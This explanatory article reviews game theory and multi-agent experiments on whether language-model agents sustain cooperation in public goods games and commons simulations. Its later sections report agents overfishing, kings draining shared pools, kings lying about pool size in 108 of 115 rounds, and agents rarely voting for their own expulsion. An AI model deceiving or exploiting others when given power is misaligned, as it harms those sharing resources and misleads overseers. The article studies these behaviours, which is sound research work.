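# Does stronger reasoning make language-model agents better or worse at sustaining cooperative norms?

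## Social dilemmas, cooperative norms and what "stronger reasoning" means

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, that takes actions as well as answering questions. Software describes a situation to the model, carries out the decision in its reply and feeds back the consequences. When several agents share a budget or a stock of computing time, each may do better by taking more or giving less than its share, but all of them do worse if every agent does so. Human groups often manage such situations through cooperative norms, which are shared patterns of contributing or showing restraint that members follow and may enforce. Since about 2024, researchers have been testing whether groups of language-model agents can sustain such norms, and whether stronger reasoning makes them better or worse at it.

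In GovSim, a simulated commons from 2024, stronger models sustained a shared resource for longer, but *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason tended to free-ride on a common pot. These findings can both be true because the games differ, researchers count different behaviours as cooperation, and "stronger reasoning" refers to several properties of a model that don't always occur together.

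### The public goods game

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if none cooperates than if all do. The prisoner's dilemma is the famous case for two players. For larger groups, economists mostly use the public goods game. Each of N players receives an endowment of e tokens and decides how many of them, c, to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor α and divides the result equally among all N players, whoever paid. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write the payoff of player i as

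payoff of i = (e − cᵢ) + α × (sum of all contributions) / N

The first term is what the player kept, the second its share of the multiplied pot.

Suppose four players each have 20 tokens and can contribute to a pot that is doubled and split equally. If everyone contributes everything, the pot of 80 becomes 160 and each player gets 40. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the pot of 60 becomes 120 and each player gets 30, so the fourth, who kept the original 20, ends with 50. Free-riding means benefiting from others' contributions in this way while contributing little or nothing.

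Each token contributed to the pot becomes two, which are split equally so that every player receives half a token. The contributor therefore has a net loss of half a token, while the group as a whole gains one. This conflict between individual and group interests arises only when the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players. Below 1, contributing would reduce the group's total, so nobody should contribute. Above the number of players, a contributor would get back more than it gave, so there would be no dilemma.

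In this game, the temptation to withhold tokens is equally strong whatever the others do. A player who withholds 20 tokens gains 10, whether the other three contribute everything (50 against 40) or nothing (20 against 10). The temptation grows with group size, because in a group of eight each token contributed returns only a quarter of a token to the contributor, instead of half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) reports a dispute about how far this applies to real public goods. Brennan and Brooks argue that each further contribution to a good such as clean air is worth less than the one before, so the temptation to free-ride rises with the number of contributors and does not depend on group size.

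A common-pool resource, or commons, poses a related problem, in which players take from a shared stock rather than pay into one. The stock, such as fish in a lake, regrows unless they take too much. According to the encyclopedia, the benefits of restraint go mostly to those who keep taking, so the temptation to take grows as others hold back. Total restraint is not the best outcome either, since nobody benefits from a pasture left ungrazed. The cooperative choice in the public goods game is obviously to pay in everything, but in a commons a well-meaning player must work out how much the stock can bear, and one who is bad at arithmetic can ruin it without any selfish intent.

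### One round and many rounds

*Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced what is now called the Nash equilibrium, which game theorists use to describe selfish play. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the four-player example, full contribution is not an equilibrium, because any one player can raise its payoff from 40 tokens to 50 by contributing nothing. Universal free-riding is an equilibrium, because a lone contributor would fall from 20 tokens to 10. In this game, keeping the tokens earns a player more whatever the others do, so game theorists call free-riding a dominant strategy.

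Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assumed that players act independently and do not communicate. Some experiments with language models let the agents talk, which can help them coordinate. But an unenforceable promise does not change the payoffs of a single round.

This analysis assumes a player that cares only about its own tokens. Human participants commonly contribute a good deal at first, then less over the rounds. It is even less clear what a language model's goal is in such a game, since it can't buy anything with the tokens. Its prompt may give it a goal, or its training may have left it with a tendency; Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately kept goals and normative hints out of their prompts. The Nash equilibrium is therefore a benchmark for these experiments rather than a good prediction of behavior.

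In some dilemmas, players also need several steps of reasoning to find the selfish answer. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a small version of the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both players receive that price. If they differ, the player who named the lower price receives it plus $2, and the other receives the lower price minus $2. Two players who both name $5 get $5 each, but either could earn $6 by naming $4 instead. If both expect the other to name $4, each does better by naming $3, and the same reasoning then leads them to $2. Players who follow this reasoning to its end get $2 each, less than half of what they would have received if both had named $5.

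The games so far have been one-shot, meaning that the players choose once and never meet again. In a repeated game, players can respond to each other's past actions, so a selfish player has to weigh an immediate gain against how the others will act in later rounds. Under a conditional strategy, a player's cooperation depends on the others' cooperation. The harshest conditional strategy is the "grim" strategy, in which a player contributes until somebody free-rides, then never contributes again.

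Suppose that three of the four players follow the grim strategy, and that after each round there is a probability δ of another. The fourth player gets 40 tokens a round while it contributes. If it free-rides, it gets 50 tokens once and 20 in every round after that. Its expected total is 40 / (1 − δ) if it always contributes and 50 + 20δ / (1 − δ) if it free-rides. The two totals are equal when δ is one third. Above that, even a purely selfish player does best to contribute, provided it expects the others to carry out their threat.

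The players must not know which round is the last. If they do, nobody has a reason to contribute in that round, because there are no later rounds to affect. Everyone can foresee this, so threatening to stop contributing in the last round can't deter anyone in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Tewolde and colleagues avoid the problem in the standard way, by flipping a weighted coin after each round to determine whether there will be another.

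How much reasoning people put into such games was disputed from the beginning. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma one hundred times, and the players did not settle into the constant defection that theory prescribed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash commented on a draft of the report, attributing the result partly to people's inability to reason backwards through a hundred moves. He also observed that the grim strategy is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. His remarks imply that stronger reasoning can have opposite effects, since a player who thinks further ahead finds more reason to defect when the last round is known but can see that cooperation pays when the end is open.

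The general result for open-ended repeated games is the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong form of it, in which players who care enough about the future can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee itself however badly the others treated it. With more than two players, the proof needs a further technical condition. Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that something close to this is possible in a long game with a fixed end, if the players are slightly unsure of one another's payoffs.

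The theorem permits full contribution, universal free-riding and many unequal arrangements in between. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible for selfish players but doesn't make it likely, and they still have to arrive at matching strategies. This is harder for groups than for pairs because, as *When Punishment Pays* explains, a player who stops contributing in response to a free-rider also hurts everyone who did contribute. A group does better with a response that targets one member.

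### What it means to sustain a norm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes norms, such as shared rules of fairness, from habits, such as brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people would keep up whatever their neighbours did. On Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, people conform to a social norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. Experiments with language models often fill a group with copies of one model. If all the copies contribute, they may be responding to each other, or they may share a habit from training. To find out which, an experimenter has to change what the other players do and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

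Researchers have used at least four kinds of conduct as evidence that agents sustain a cooperative norm. The most direct is contributing to a shared pot at one's own expense. In a commons, the counterpart is holding back, which means taking no more than the stock can replace. The two seem similar, but holding back also requires the agent to estimate correctly how much it can take.

In many games an agent can spend its own tokens on a sanction, meaning a reward or punishment for another agent. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games*, costly punishment in human groups stabilised cooperation that otherwise collapsed, although the net gain was small and came only after many rounds. Enforcement is itself a public good, because everyone benefits when free-riders start contributing but only the punisher pays. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order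 free riders* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of free-rider. First-order free-riders don't contribute to the common project, while second-order free-riders may well contribute fully but leave the cost of punishing to others. Punishing second-order free-riders is also costly, so there will be third-order free-riders, and the problem repeats indefinitely.

Finally, cooperation can be judged by the group's outcome over time, such as whether the lake still holds fish or contributions are still high in the final round. The usual measure in commons simulations is the survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource lasts to the end. It describes the whole group, so one greedy agent can make a run fail even if all the others were careful. A run can also survive while a few agents take most of the catch.

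These four do not always go together, as Ozono and colleagues found in an experiment with human participants. Groups of four played fifteen rounds of a public goods game and could also pay into a fund that punished offenders automatically. When punishment was expensive, contributions were highest if the fund first punished members who had not supported it and then punished non-contributors. But those groups ended up no richer than the rest. They spent more on punishment and kept paying into the fund after everybody was already contributing in full. Measuring only contributions would therefore make that arrangement look better for the members than it was.

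### Three meanings of "stronger reasoning"

A "stronger" model can mean a more capable one, which performs better across tasks in general, as shown by scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) or by ratings that compare models. Such scores have little to do with group behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues identified only two benchmarks on multi-agent settings among the hundreds that three popular leaderboards tracked in April 2026. A more capable model also tends to differ from a weaker one in many other ways, including its size, training data and developer.

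"Stronger reasoning" can also refer to a reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1. Developers train these models, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times, and the training reinforces whatever led to a good score. For reasoning models, the tasks are often mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This training may affect the model's choices as well as lengthen its reasoning. A natural conjecture is that a model that has spent much of its training looking for the one correct answer might treat a public goods game as another such problem and choose the textbook solution, which is to contribute nothing.

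The narrowest meaning of "stronger reasoning" is that the same model reasons more before it decides. Many recent models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns written reasoning on or off or changes its length. An experimenter can also ask an ordinary model to reason step by step. This is the cleanest of the comparisons because the underlying model stays fixed, so any change in behaviour comes from the change in deliberation. But it cannot show the effects of reasoning training, because a reasoning model has still had that training when its thinking is switched off.

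A result about one of these need not hold for the others. If a new model manages a fishery better than its predecessor, it may simply have calculated the regrowth of the stock more accurately. That wouldn't show whether it would contribute to a shared pot when it could get away with contributing nothing. If a reasoning model contributes less than an ordinary one, its long deliberation may have led it to the selfish answer, or its training may have made it less generous before it began reasoning. Comparing the two models would not help separate these explanations, but varying how long the reasoning model thinks would. Game theory also can't settle in advance whether a careful reasoner will cooperate, because the most profitable choice depends on whether the game has a fixed end and how the other players respond.

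These meanings are easily conflated. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared ordinary models such as GPT-4o with reasoning models, and also ran one reasoning model, o3-mini, at low, medium and high settings, so their experiment bears on two of the three meanings. But in one caption they move from "reasoning capabilities" to "increased model capability" within a single sentence. The design does not support that further step, because some of the reasoning models, including o1-mini and o3-mini, were the small, cheap versions in their maker's range and were not chosen to represent the most capable systems of the day.

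## GovSim: the commons simulation in which stronger models lasted longer

The optimistic finding comes from GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put groups of language-model agents in charge of a shared lake, pasture or river and counted how many months the resource lasted. Most models ruined it at the first harvest. Only the strongest models of the time ever made it last a full simulated year, and the best of them did so in only about half of its runs.

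The newest of those models was GPT-4o, from May 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. Researchers have since run GovSim on newer models, such as GPT-4.1 in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). They have also extended the design so that agents write and vote on their own rules, in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026).

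### One simulated month

In the fishing version, five agents called John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. All five run on the same model. At the start of each month, every agent learns how much fish there is and privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons. The software then removes all five catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, it instead hands out the fish one ton at a time, at random, until none are left.

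A "mayor" controlled by the software then announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat, where they can propose a limit or complain about another agent's catch. Afterwards, each agent records what to remember. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. A run lasts at most twelve months. The first harvest comes before the first conversation, so a group that takes far too much at the start collapses the stock before it can discuss a limit.

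Each agent reads in its prompt that it earns $1,000 per ton of fish and that its goal is to optimise its own income over many months. The prompt has no instruction to conserve the fish or share them fairly. The rules also don't specify a final month, so the agents can't plan to take all the fish in the last one.

The sustainability threshold is the most that the group can take without leaving a smaller stock next month. If the lake holds h tons and the group takes x, then h − x tons remain, and these double. The stock does not shrink as long as

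2 × (h − x) ≥ h, which means x ≤ h / 2

The group can therefore take 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 tons per agent. An agent that catches 10 tons every month ends the year with 120. If the group empties the lake in the first month, its members get an average of 20 tons each and nothing afterwards.

An agent can still gain by taking more than its share. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each from a full lake and the fifth takes 20. The remaining 40 tons double to 80. The group must leave 50 tons the next month for the lake to refill, so it can take only 30, or 6 tons each. Over the two months the greedy agent gets 26 tons and the others get 16, whereas restraint would have given everyone 20. But an agent that tries to take everything does badly. If it asks for 100 tons while the others ask for 10 each, it gets about 60 tons once, half of what a year of restraint would have brought it. Unlike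 in a one-shot public goods game, even a selfish agent has good reason to conserve the fish if it thinks ahead, so a high score in GovSim may show foresight more than generosity.

In the pasture version, shepherds decide how many flocks to graze on 100 hectares of grass. In the pollution version, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of widgets they make pollutes 1% of its water. All three versions use the same arithmetic. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that all GovSim agents have the same role and the same right to harvest. That makes an equal split an easy rule to agree on, which it often isn't in a real fishery.

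### Which models kept the resource alive

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each setting, using different random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices). The table shows how many of each model's fifteen runs lasted all twelve months.

| Model | Lake (of 5) | Pasture (of 5) | River (of 5) | Survival rate over all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 | 53.3% |
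| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Every other model failed in all fifteen runs, usually within the first two months. Those included GPT-3.5, the two smaller Claude 3 models, and all the Llama and Mistral models.

The best evidence that capability mattered comes from comparing models by the same developer. Survival rates for OpenAI's models were 0% for GPT-3.5, 6.7% for GPT-4, and 40% and 53.3% for GPT-4's two successors. Among Anthropic's models, only Opus, the largest, ever succeeded. The larger of the two Qwen models also did better than the smaller.

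The order of the top three is much less certain, since GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus by a single run. It also changes with the setting. Claude 3 Opus managed the pasture better than any other model but ruined the river in the first month of every run. GPT-4-turbo preserved the lake in every run but never preserved the pasture. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because agents need to track only one quantity, fish, while the other settings involve two, such as sheep and grass. Because the setting could determine whether a model passed or failed, the fifteen runs are better treated as three tests, each repeated five times.

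The survival rate also doesn't measure how well the agents used the resource. Piatti and colleagues measured this as efficiency, which compares the group's total catch with the 600 tons it could have taken over the year by harvesting 50 tons a month. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both kept the lake from collapsing in every run, but GPT-4-turbo reached 91% efficiency and GPT-4o only 59%. GPT-4o's agents left far more fish in the lake than they needed to. Piatti and colleagues also measured equality, which is highest when all agents catch the same total, and over-usage, the share of individual catches above the sustainable amount.

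### What the stronger models were better at

To find out why some models lasted longer, Piatti and colleagues gave each model four tests of simpler skills. Each test had 150 questions, generated from templates by varying the numbers. They then fitted a straight line relating accuracy to average survival time in the simulation across models. R² is the share of the variation in survival time that the line accounts for, with 1 meaning a perfect fit.

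| Test | What the model had to do (lake version) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation dynamics | Work out next month's stock if each agent catches a given amount | 0.69 |
| Sustainable action | Choose its own catch, with no group to talk to; any sustainable amount counts as correct | 0.92 |
| Threshold, with assumption | Find the largest catch per agent that keeps the stock level, when told that all catch the same | 0.76 |
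| Threshold, from beliefs | Answer the same question without being told that all catch the same | 0.82 |

These figures are high, but they can't show that any one skill caused a model to survive longer. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and some other ability that none of the tests measures may explain their survival. Many of the models also survived barely more than a month, so the slope of each line depends on a few stronger ones.

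The question in the best-fitting test is almost word for word the one that agents answer at every harvest, so the fit of 0.92 mainly shows that models which overfish alone also overfish in a group. Piatti and colleagues treat the last test as a measure of whether a model can form beliefs about other agents, but its wording still refers to how much "each fisherman" can catch, which nearly gives away the assumption that the test is supposed to leave out.

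Individual models' scores are more informative than the fitted lines. When told that all agents would catch the same amount, Llama-3-70B found the threshold in at least 97% of cases in every setting. But when asked how much it would take itself, it chose a sustainable amount at most 4% of the time, and its groups never got past the first month. Similarly, in the river setting, Claude 3 Opus answered at least 99% of both kinds of threshold question correctly but chose a sustainable level of production in only 10% of cases.

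So being able to calculate the limit was not enough. These models may not have thought to calculate it when choosing a catch, or they may have known the limit and decided to exceed it. Piatti and colleagues favour an explanation of the first kind, that the weaker models fail to think through how greedy actions will affect the group over time. Their next experiment gives this some support.

### Asking what happens if everybody does it

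Universalization means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did the same. To prompt this reasoning, Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. That amount was the sustainable limit, which is 10 tons per agent when the lake is full.

The added sentence lengthened average survival by about four months and raised the average gain per agent by 29 units. These averages exclude Claude 3 Opus, which cost too much to run. GPT-4o now sustained the resource in all fifteen runs. Llama-3-70B went from one month to twelve in every lake and river run, but it still ruined the pasture immediately. The sentence did not help some of the weakest models, such as Llama-2-13B, which did not last a month longer in any setting.

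The sentence changed neither the payoffs nor the goal in the prompt. If Llama-3-70B had been deliberately overfishing for its own gain, being told a fact it could already work out should have made little difference. Its improvement suggests that it had not been taking the limit into account, though the sentence may also have acted as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

It is harder to tell whether the moral idea contributed to the improvement, because the sentence also gives the answer to the arithmetic problem. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tried other kinds of prompt and found that those with explicit figures consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones. They concluded that the improvement came mainly from the number. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which reuses GovSim's rules to test a method of coordination, leaves the sentence out because it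 would supply the reasoning that the agents are supposed to do themselves. The universalization result is therefore good evidence that many agents failed because they had not done the calculation, but it is only weak evidence that moral reasoning makes them cooperate.

### Silent groups and a selfish newcomer

Piatti and colleagues also ran the simulation without group chat, using the four models with survival rates above 10%. Over-usage rose by 22 percentage points. Groups without chat lasted about one month less on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

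Results varied widely between the settings, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o's agents preserved the lake for all twelve months without communicating, even though nearly a third of their catches were above the limit. In the river setting, removing conversation cut their average survival time from 9.2 months to 2.4. Qwen-110B's agents preserved the lake for longer when they could not talk. Conversation seems to have helped most when a strong model struggled with the setting.

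Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo classify the agents' messages, and it labeled 54% as negotiation, 45% as exchanging information, and 1% as a third type that covered punishing others and making excuses for oneself. These labels are rough, since a human annotator agreed with the model's more detailed labels on 72% of a sample. The rules give agents no way to fine or exclude anyone, so the only consequences for a greedy agent are criticism and whatever the others decide to take the next month. GovSim can therefore show whether agents hold back and persuade each other to agree on a limit, but not whether they would accept a loss to enforce one.

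The experiment comes closest to testing enforcement when it adds a selfish newcomer. Four agents running on GPT-4o had three months to settle into a pattern before the fifth joined. The newcomer had no information about those months, and was prompted to make money, not to care whether any fish were left, and to be willing to break the rules. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and average survival time fell from 9.3 months to 6.6. Catches also became much less equal.

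In a conversation that Piatti and colleagues reproduce, the newcomer has taken 40 of the 80 tons caught that month. The others object politely, and the newcomer offers to discuss a more balanced plan. In some runs it reduced its catch after such talks. This suggests that a group's norm can spread to an outsider through conversation alone. However, the outsider was a chat model from the same developer, and such models may give way easily when someone complains.

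The fall in average survival also comes entirely from three runs, one with the pasture and two with the river, where GPT-4o had already been struggling. The groups with a lake survived all five runs with or without a newcomer. The original four agents were also given a new instruction, which told them that they cared about their village and its people. The comparison therefore changes two things at once, and a newcomer might do more damage to a group without that instruction.

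### Repeating the experiment

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) at the University of Amsterdam reran eight of the original models on the lake, three times each. As in the original study, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted twelve months in every run, and the other six collapsed within two months. The universalization sentence again helped most of the weaker models, adding ten months for both Llama-3 models and eleven for GPT-3.5, but the two Llama-2 models gained nothing.

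Curvo and colleagues lacked the computing time and money to rerun the pasture and river scenarios or test the Claude models again. They also did not repeat the sub-skill tests, the runs with silent groups or the runs with a newcomer. They therefore confirmed the result only for the lake, where the original models had done best, and left the less stable results unchecked.

One measure, over-usage, did not match. For Llama-3-70B on the lake, Piatti and colleagues reported 39% and Curvo and colleagues reported 100%. The fish were gone almost at once in both cases, so the two teams' software probably counted catches differently. The mismatch matters for the experiment with silent groups, because silence had its clearest effect on over-usage.

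Curvo and colleagues also tested models that were not in the original experiment. DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, preserved the lake in every run and took almost exactly the ideal amount of fish. GPT-4o-mini, the small version of GPT-4o, emptied the lake in the first month but managed it perfectly when the universalization sentence was added to its prompt. Translating the prompts into Japanese made little difference to how long the models lasted.

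Changing the scenario made far more difference. In the new one, the agents shared a house in which rubbish piled up, and each had to decide how much to take out, even though doing so left it worse off. Most of the models that had emptied the lake, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-2-13B, kept the house habitable for all twelve months. Curvo and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A simpler explanation is that a model that names a large number without much thought will destroy the lake but clear the house. If so, these models were no more cooperative in the house than they had been at the lake.

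One extension mixed models within a group. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four running on DeepSeek-V3, it typically caught too much in the first month and cut back after the others objected, and the lake survived in all three runs. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three running on DeepSeek-V3, the lake survived in one run out of three. With three or more GPT-4o-mini agents, it was gone almost immediately. Curvo and colleagues emphasise that strong models can steer weaker ones towards restraint. But a single GPT-4o-mini agent that was careless, not hostile, ruined every run with four GPT-4-turbo agents, after less than four months on average, although groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents had never lost the lake.

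Piatti and colleagues tested no reasoning models in 2024. They instructed all agents to think step by step before naming a catch, and ran no comparison without that instruction. Their results therefore concern capability and do not show what training for reasoning or longer thinking would do. The first evidence on reasoning models in GovSim came from a second reproduction, by van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, who found that reasoning models did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio and colleagues found that a small model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could sustain the resource, so success in GovSim no longer required one of the largest models.

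## Later commons simulations with newer models

In 2024, only the strongest models ever kept the fish stock in GovSim's lake from collapsing for a simulated year. By 2026, several small, cheap models could do so in similar games, as long as fish were plentiful and every agent had the same rights. The same models often failed when the lake shrank, when one agent could take more than the rest, or when the agents had to share a scarce resource without talking. In four studies from May to September 2026, these conditions affected the outcome more than the model's capability did.

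### A shrinking lake

Gregory Rehm of Meta made the widest comparison in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, varying both the model and the difficulty of the game. He kept the rules of GovSim's fishing version but added a survival minimum. An agent that cannot get 7 tons in a round from its catch or savings starves and leaves the game permanently.

In the basic game, the group can take 50 tons every round and needs only 35. In the two harsher games, the lake's capacity falls over the first few rounds. In one, it falls to 65 tons, which supports a harvest of 32.5. Over twelve rounds, five agents have just enough fish, but only if they save some of the early surplus. In the harshest game, capacity falls to 56 tons, which supports a harvest of 28, enough for four agents. Fishing alone can't keep all five alive, so the group has to expel somebody,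 draw on resources from outside the lake or let somebody starve.

In some runs, the agents could also pass laws by majority vote. They wrote these as short computer programs that could limit catches, fine agents, move savings between them or expel a member. Rehm ran each of eight models five times in each condition. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached round twelve without anyone starving, including runs in which the group expelled a member.

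| Model | Basic game, no laws | Basic game, laws | Lake shrinks to 65 tons, laws | Lake shrinks to 56 tons, laws | Lake shrinks to 56 tons, laws and thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
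| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All eight | 52.5 | 75 | 5 | 2.5 | 27.5 |

Without laws, the harsher games defeated every model except Qwen 3.5 Flash, which got through two of its five runs with the 65-ton lake.

Larger models still did better in some families. Claude Sonnet beat the smaller Haiku, and GPT-5.4 Mini did slightly better than the smaller Nano, although a single run can shift a score by 20 points. The two Qwen models tied in the basic game. Mistral Large 3 did worse than Mistral Small 4. In the basic game without laws, Large 3's groups never took more than the sustainable amount and the lake always lasted, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents lived to the end. The others starved even though the lake could have fed all five.

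The crudest failure of 2024, in which one agent took more than the whole group could sustainably take, had almost disappeared. Rehm found it in no more than 1.08% of harvests in any condition. When newer models overfished, it was because several moderate catches added up to too much. Without laws, for example, Claude Haiku's groups exceeded the group's limit in every round of the basic game and lasted fewer than three rounds on average.

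GPT-5.4 Mini failed in a different way. In the basic game, its agents caught an average of exactly 7 tons each per round, the minimum they needed. With the 65-ton lake, every run ended after eight rounds with a total catch close to 280 tons, which is what five agents would take at 7 tons each per round. The agents seem to have kept to the same catch as the lake shrank, without saving the early surplus or cutting back in time. Their apparent restraint in the basic game may have been a fixed habit that happened to suit a full lake.

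In the basic game, the share of successful runs rose from 52.5% to 75% with laws, but this gain is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for having run six such tests. In the harsher games, laws made almost no difference.

### Voting on who has to leave

The agents in the harshest game saw that the group was too large. They proposed 118 laws whose preview named the members who would be expelled, but only two passed. Agents that a law would expel voted for it 6% of the time, and agents that it would spare voted for it 18% of the time. Selfishness is only part of the explanation, because 91 of the 118 proposals would have expelled two or more members at once, even though losing one early enough would have left a group that the lake could feed.

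Turning on thinking mode raised the share of successful runs from 2.5% to 27.5% and the share of proposals that passed from 24% to 62%. Every successful run involved expelling members. GPT-5.4 Nano proposed no expulsions without thinking and 39 with it, of which 29 passed. But the groups expelled far more members than they had to. Runs that reached round twelve ended with about two agents alive on average, although the lake could have fed four. Thinking also hurt one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, whose runs shortened from an average of 10.4 rounds to 2.8.

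Without thinking mode, a starting fund of 100 units did just as well, also raising the share of successful runs to 27.5%. Ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members by sharing out the fund.

Rehm also asked models to vote on a fixed law that expelled one named agent, changing only the information around it. When the lake could feed only four, agents approved their own expulsion on 34% of ballots. A note presenting sacrifice for the community as a virtue raised this to 91%, and a note telling agents to pursue their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. So the votes in the main experiment don't show a stable preference for self-preservation that would rise or fall with a model's capability.

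### One agent with more power

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Abhilekh Borah changed the agents' rights instead of the resource. Four copies of a model share a pool worth $120. After each of twelve rounds, whatever remains doubles, up to the same $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent can normally take up to $30 a round, and its payoff for the round is

payoff = (amount taken) / 3 + (amount left in the pool) / 4

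An agent that takes another $3 gains 1 but loses 0.75 because the pool shrinks, for a net gain of 0.25. Each of the other three agents loses 0.75. The agents cannot discuss this with each other.

Borah varied the agents' power by changing the order of moves and the limit on taking, following an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker had run with people. In the boss game, three workers choose first, and the boss sees their choices before taking up to $30, the same limit the workers have. In the king game, the king moves last and can take everything left. In a third version, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and can lie about it. The table shows the percentage of runs, out of five per game, in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

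| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 (fast, non-reasoning) | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
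| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the agents were equals, the game was too easy to distinguish the models. The results also slightly overstate how well the models cooperated, because the prompt stated how many rounds were left. Llama-3.3-70B's groups earned exactly $920 in every run, which is what four agents earn if each takes a sustainable $15 for eleven rounds and the full $30 in the last. Two other models earned the same amount. These groups cooperated until the final round and then emptied the pool, but their runs still count toward a 100% survival rate.

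The models' results differed more under a king, but not in order of capability. GPT-4o, from 2024, outlasted the newer and stronger GPT-5. Of the two models that Borah classes as reasoning models, o3 did better than most and o4-mini did worst of all. He counts GPT-5 as a non-reasoning model, although it has a thinking mode, so the experiment does not cleanly compare reasoning and non-reasoning models.

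Borah tested whether six of the models could choose a sustainable amount. Accuracy on this test correlated with how long groups of equals survived (r = 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). With only six models, the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.091, above the usual cut-off of 0.05). It also depends entirely on o4-mini, which had the lowest accuracy (82%) and was the only model whose groups ever collapsed.

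In games with a king, accuracy on the test questions hardly mattered. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in every test question, but its kings took 96% of what the others had left and ended every game in the first round. Across the same six models, the share the king took had a correlation of −0.93 with survival time. This correlation is less informative than it looks, because a king who takes nearly everything makes the pool collapse by definition. It shows that the kings' conduct ended the games, but not why some models' kings held back.

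Misunderstanding the rules probably does not explain this behavior, since all six models chose the more profitable long-term strategy in at least 92% of questions that asked them to choose between it and taking the maximum immediately. Simple self-interest does not explain it either, because restraint would have earned the king far more over the whole game. A king who takes $72 and empties the pool earns about $24, whereas an agent in a group that takes $15 each earns $20 every round. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also behaved much the same when Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels, so the role names were not the cause.

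The models' written reasoning did change with their power. In a small sample, human annotators judged that 80% of GPT-5's explanations were concerned with the group's welfare when it was boss, 25% when it was king, and none when it was a king who could misreport the size of the pool. Kings with that option misstated the size in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by understating it. The lies brought the king a larger share but did not clearly make the pool collapse sooner.

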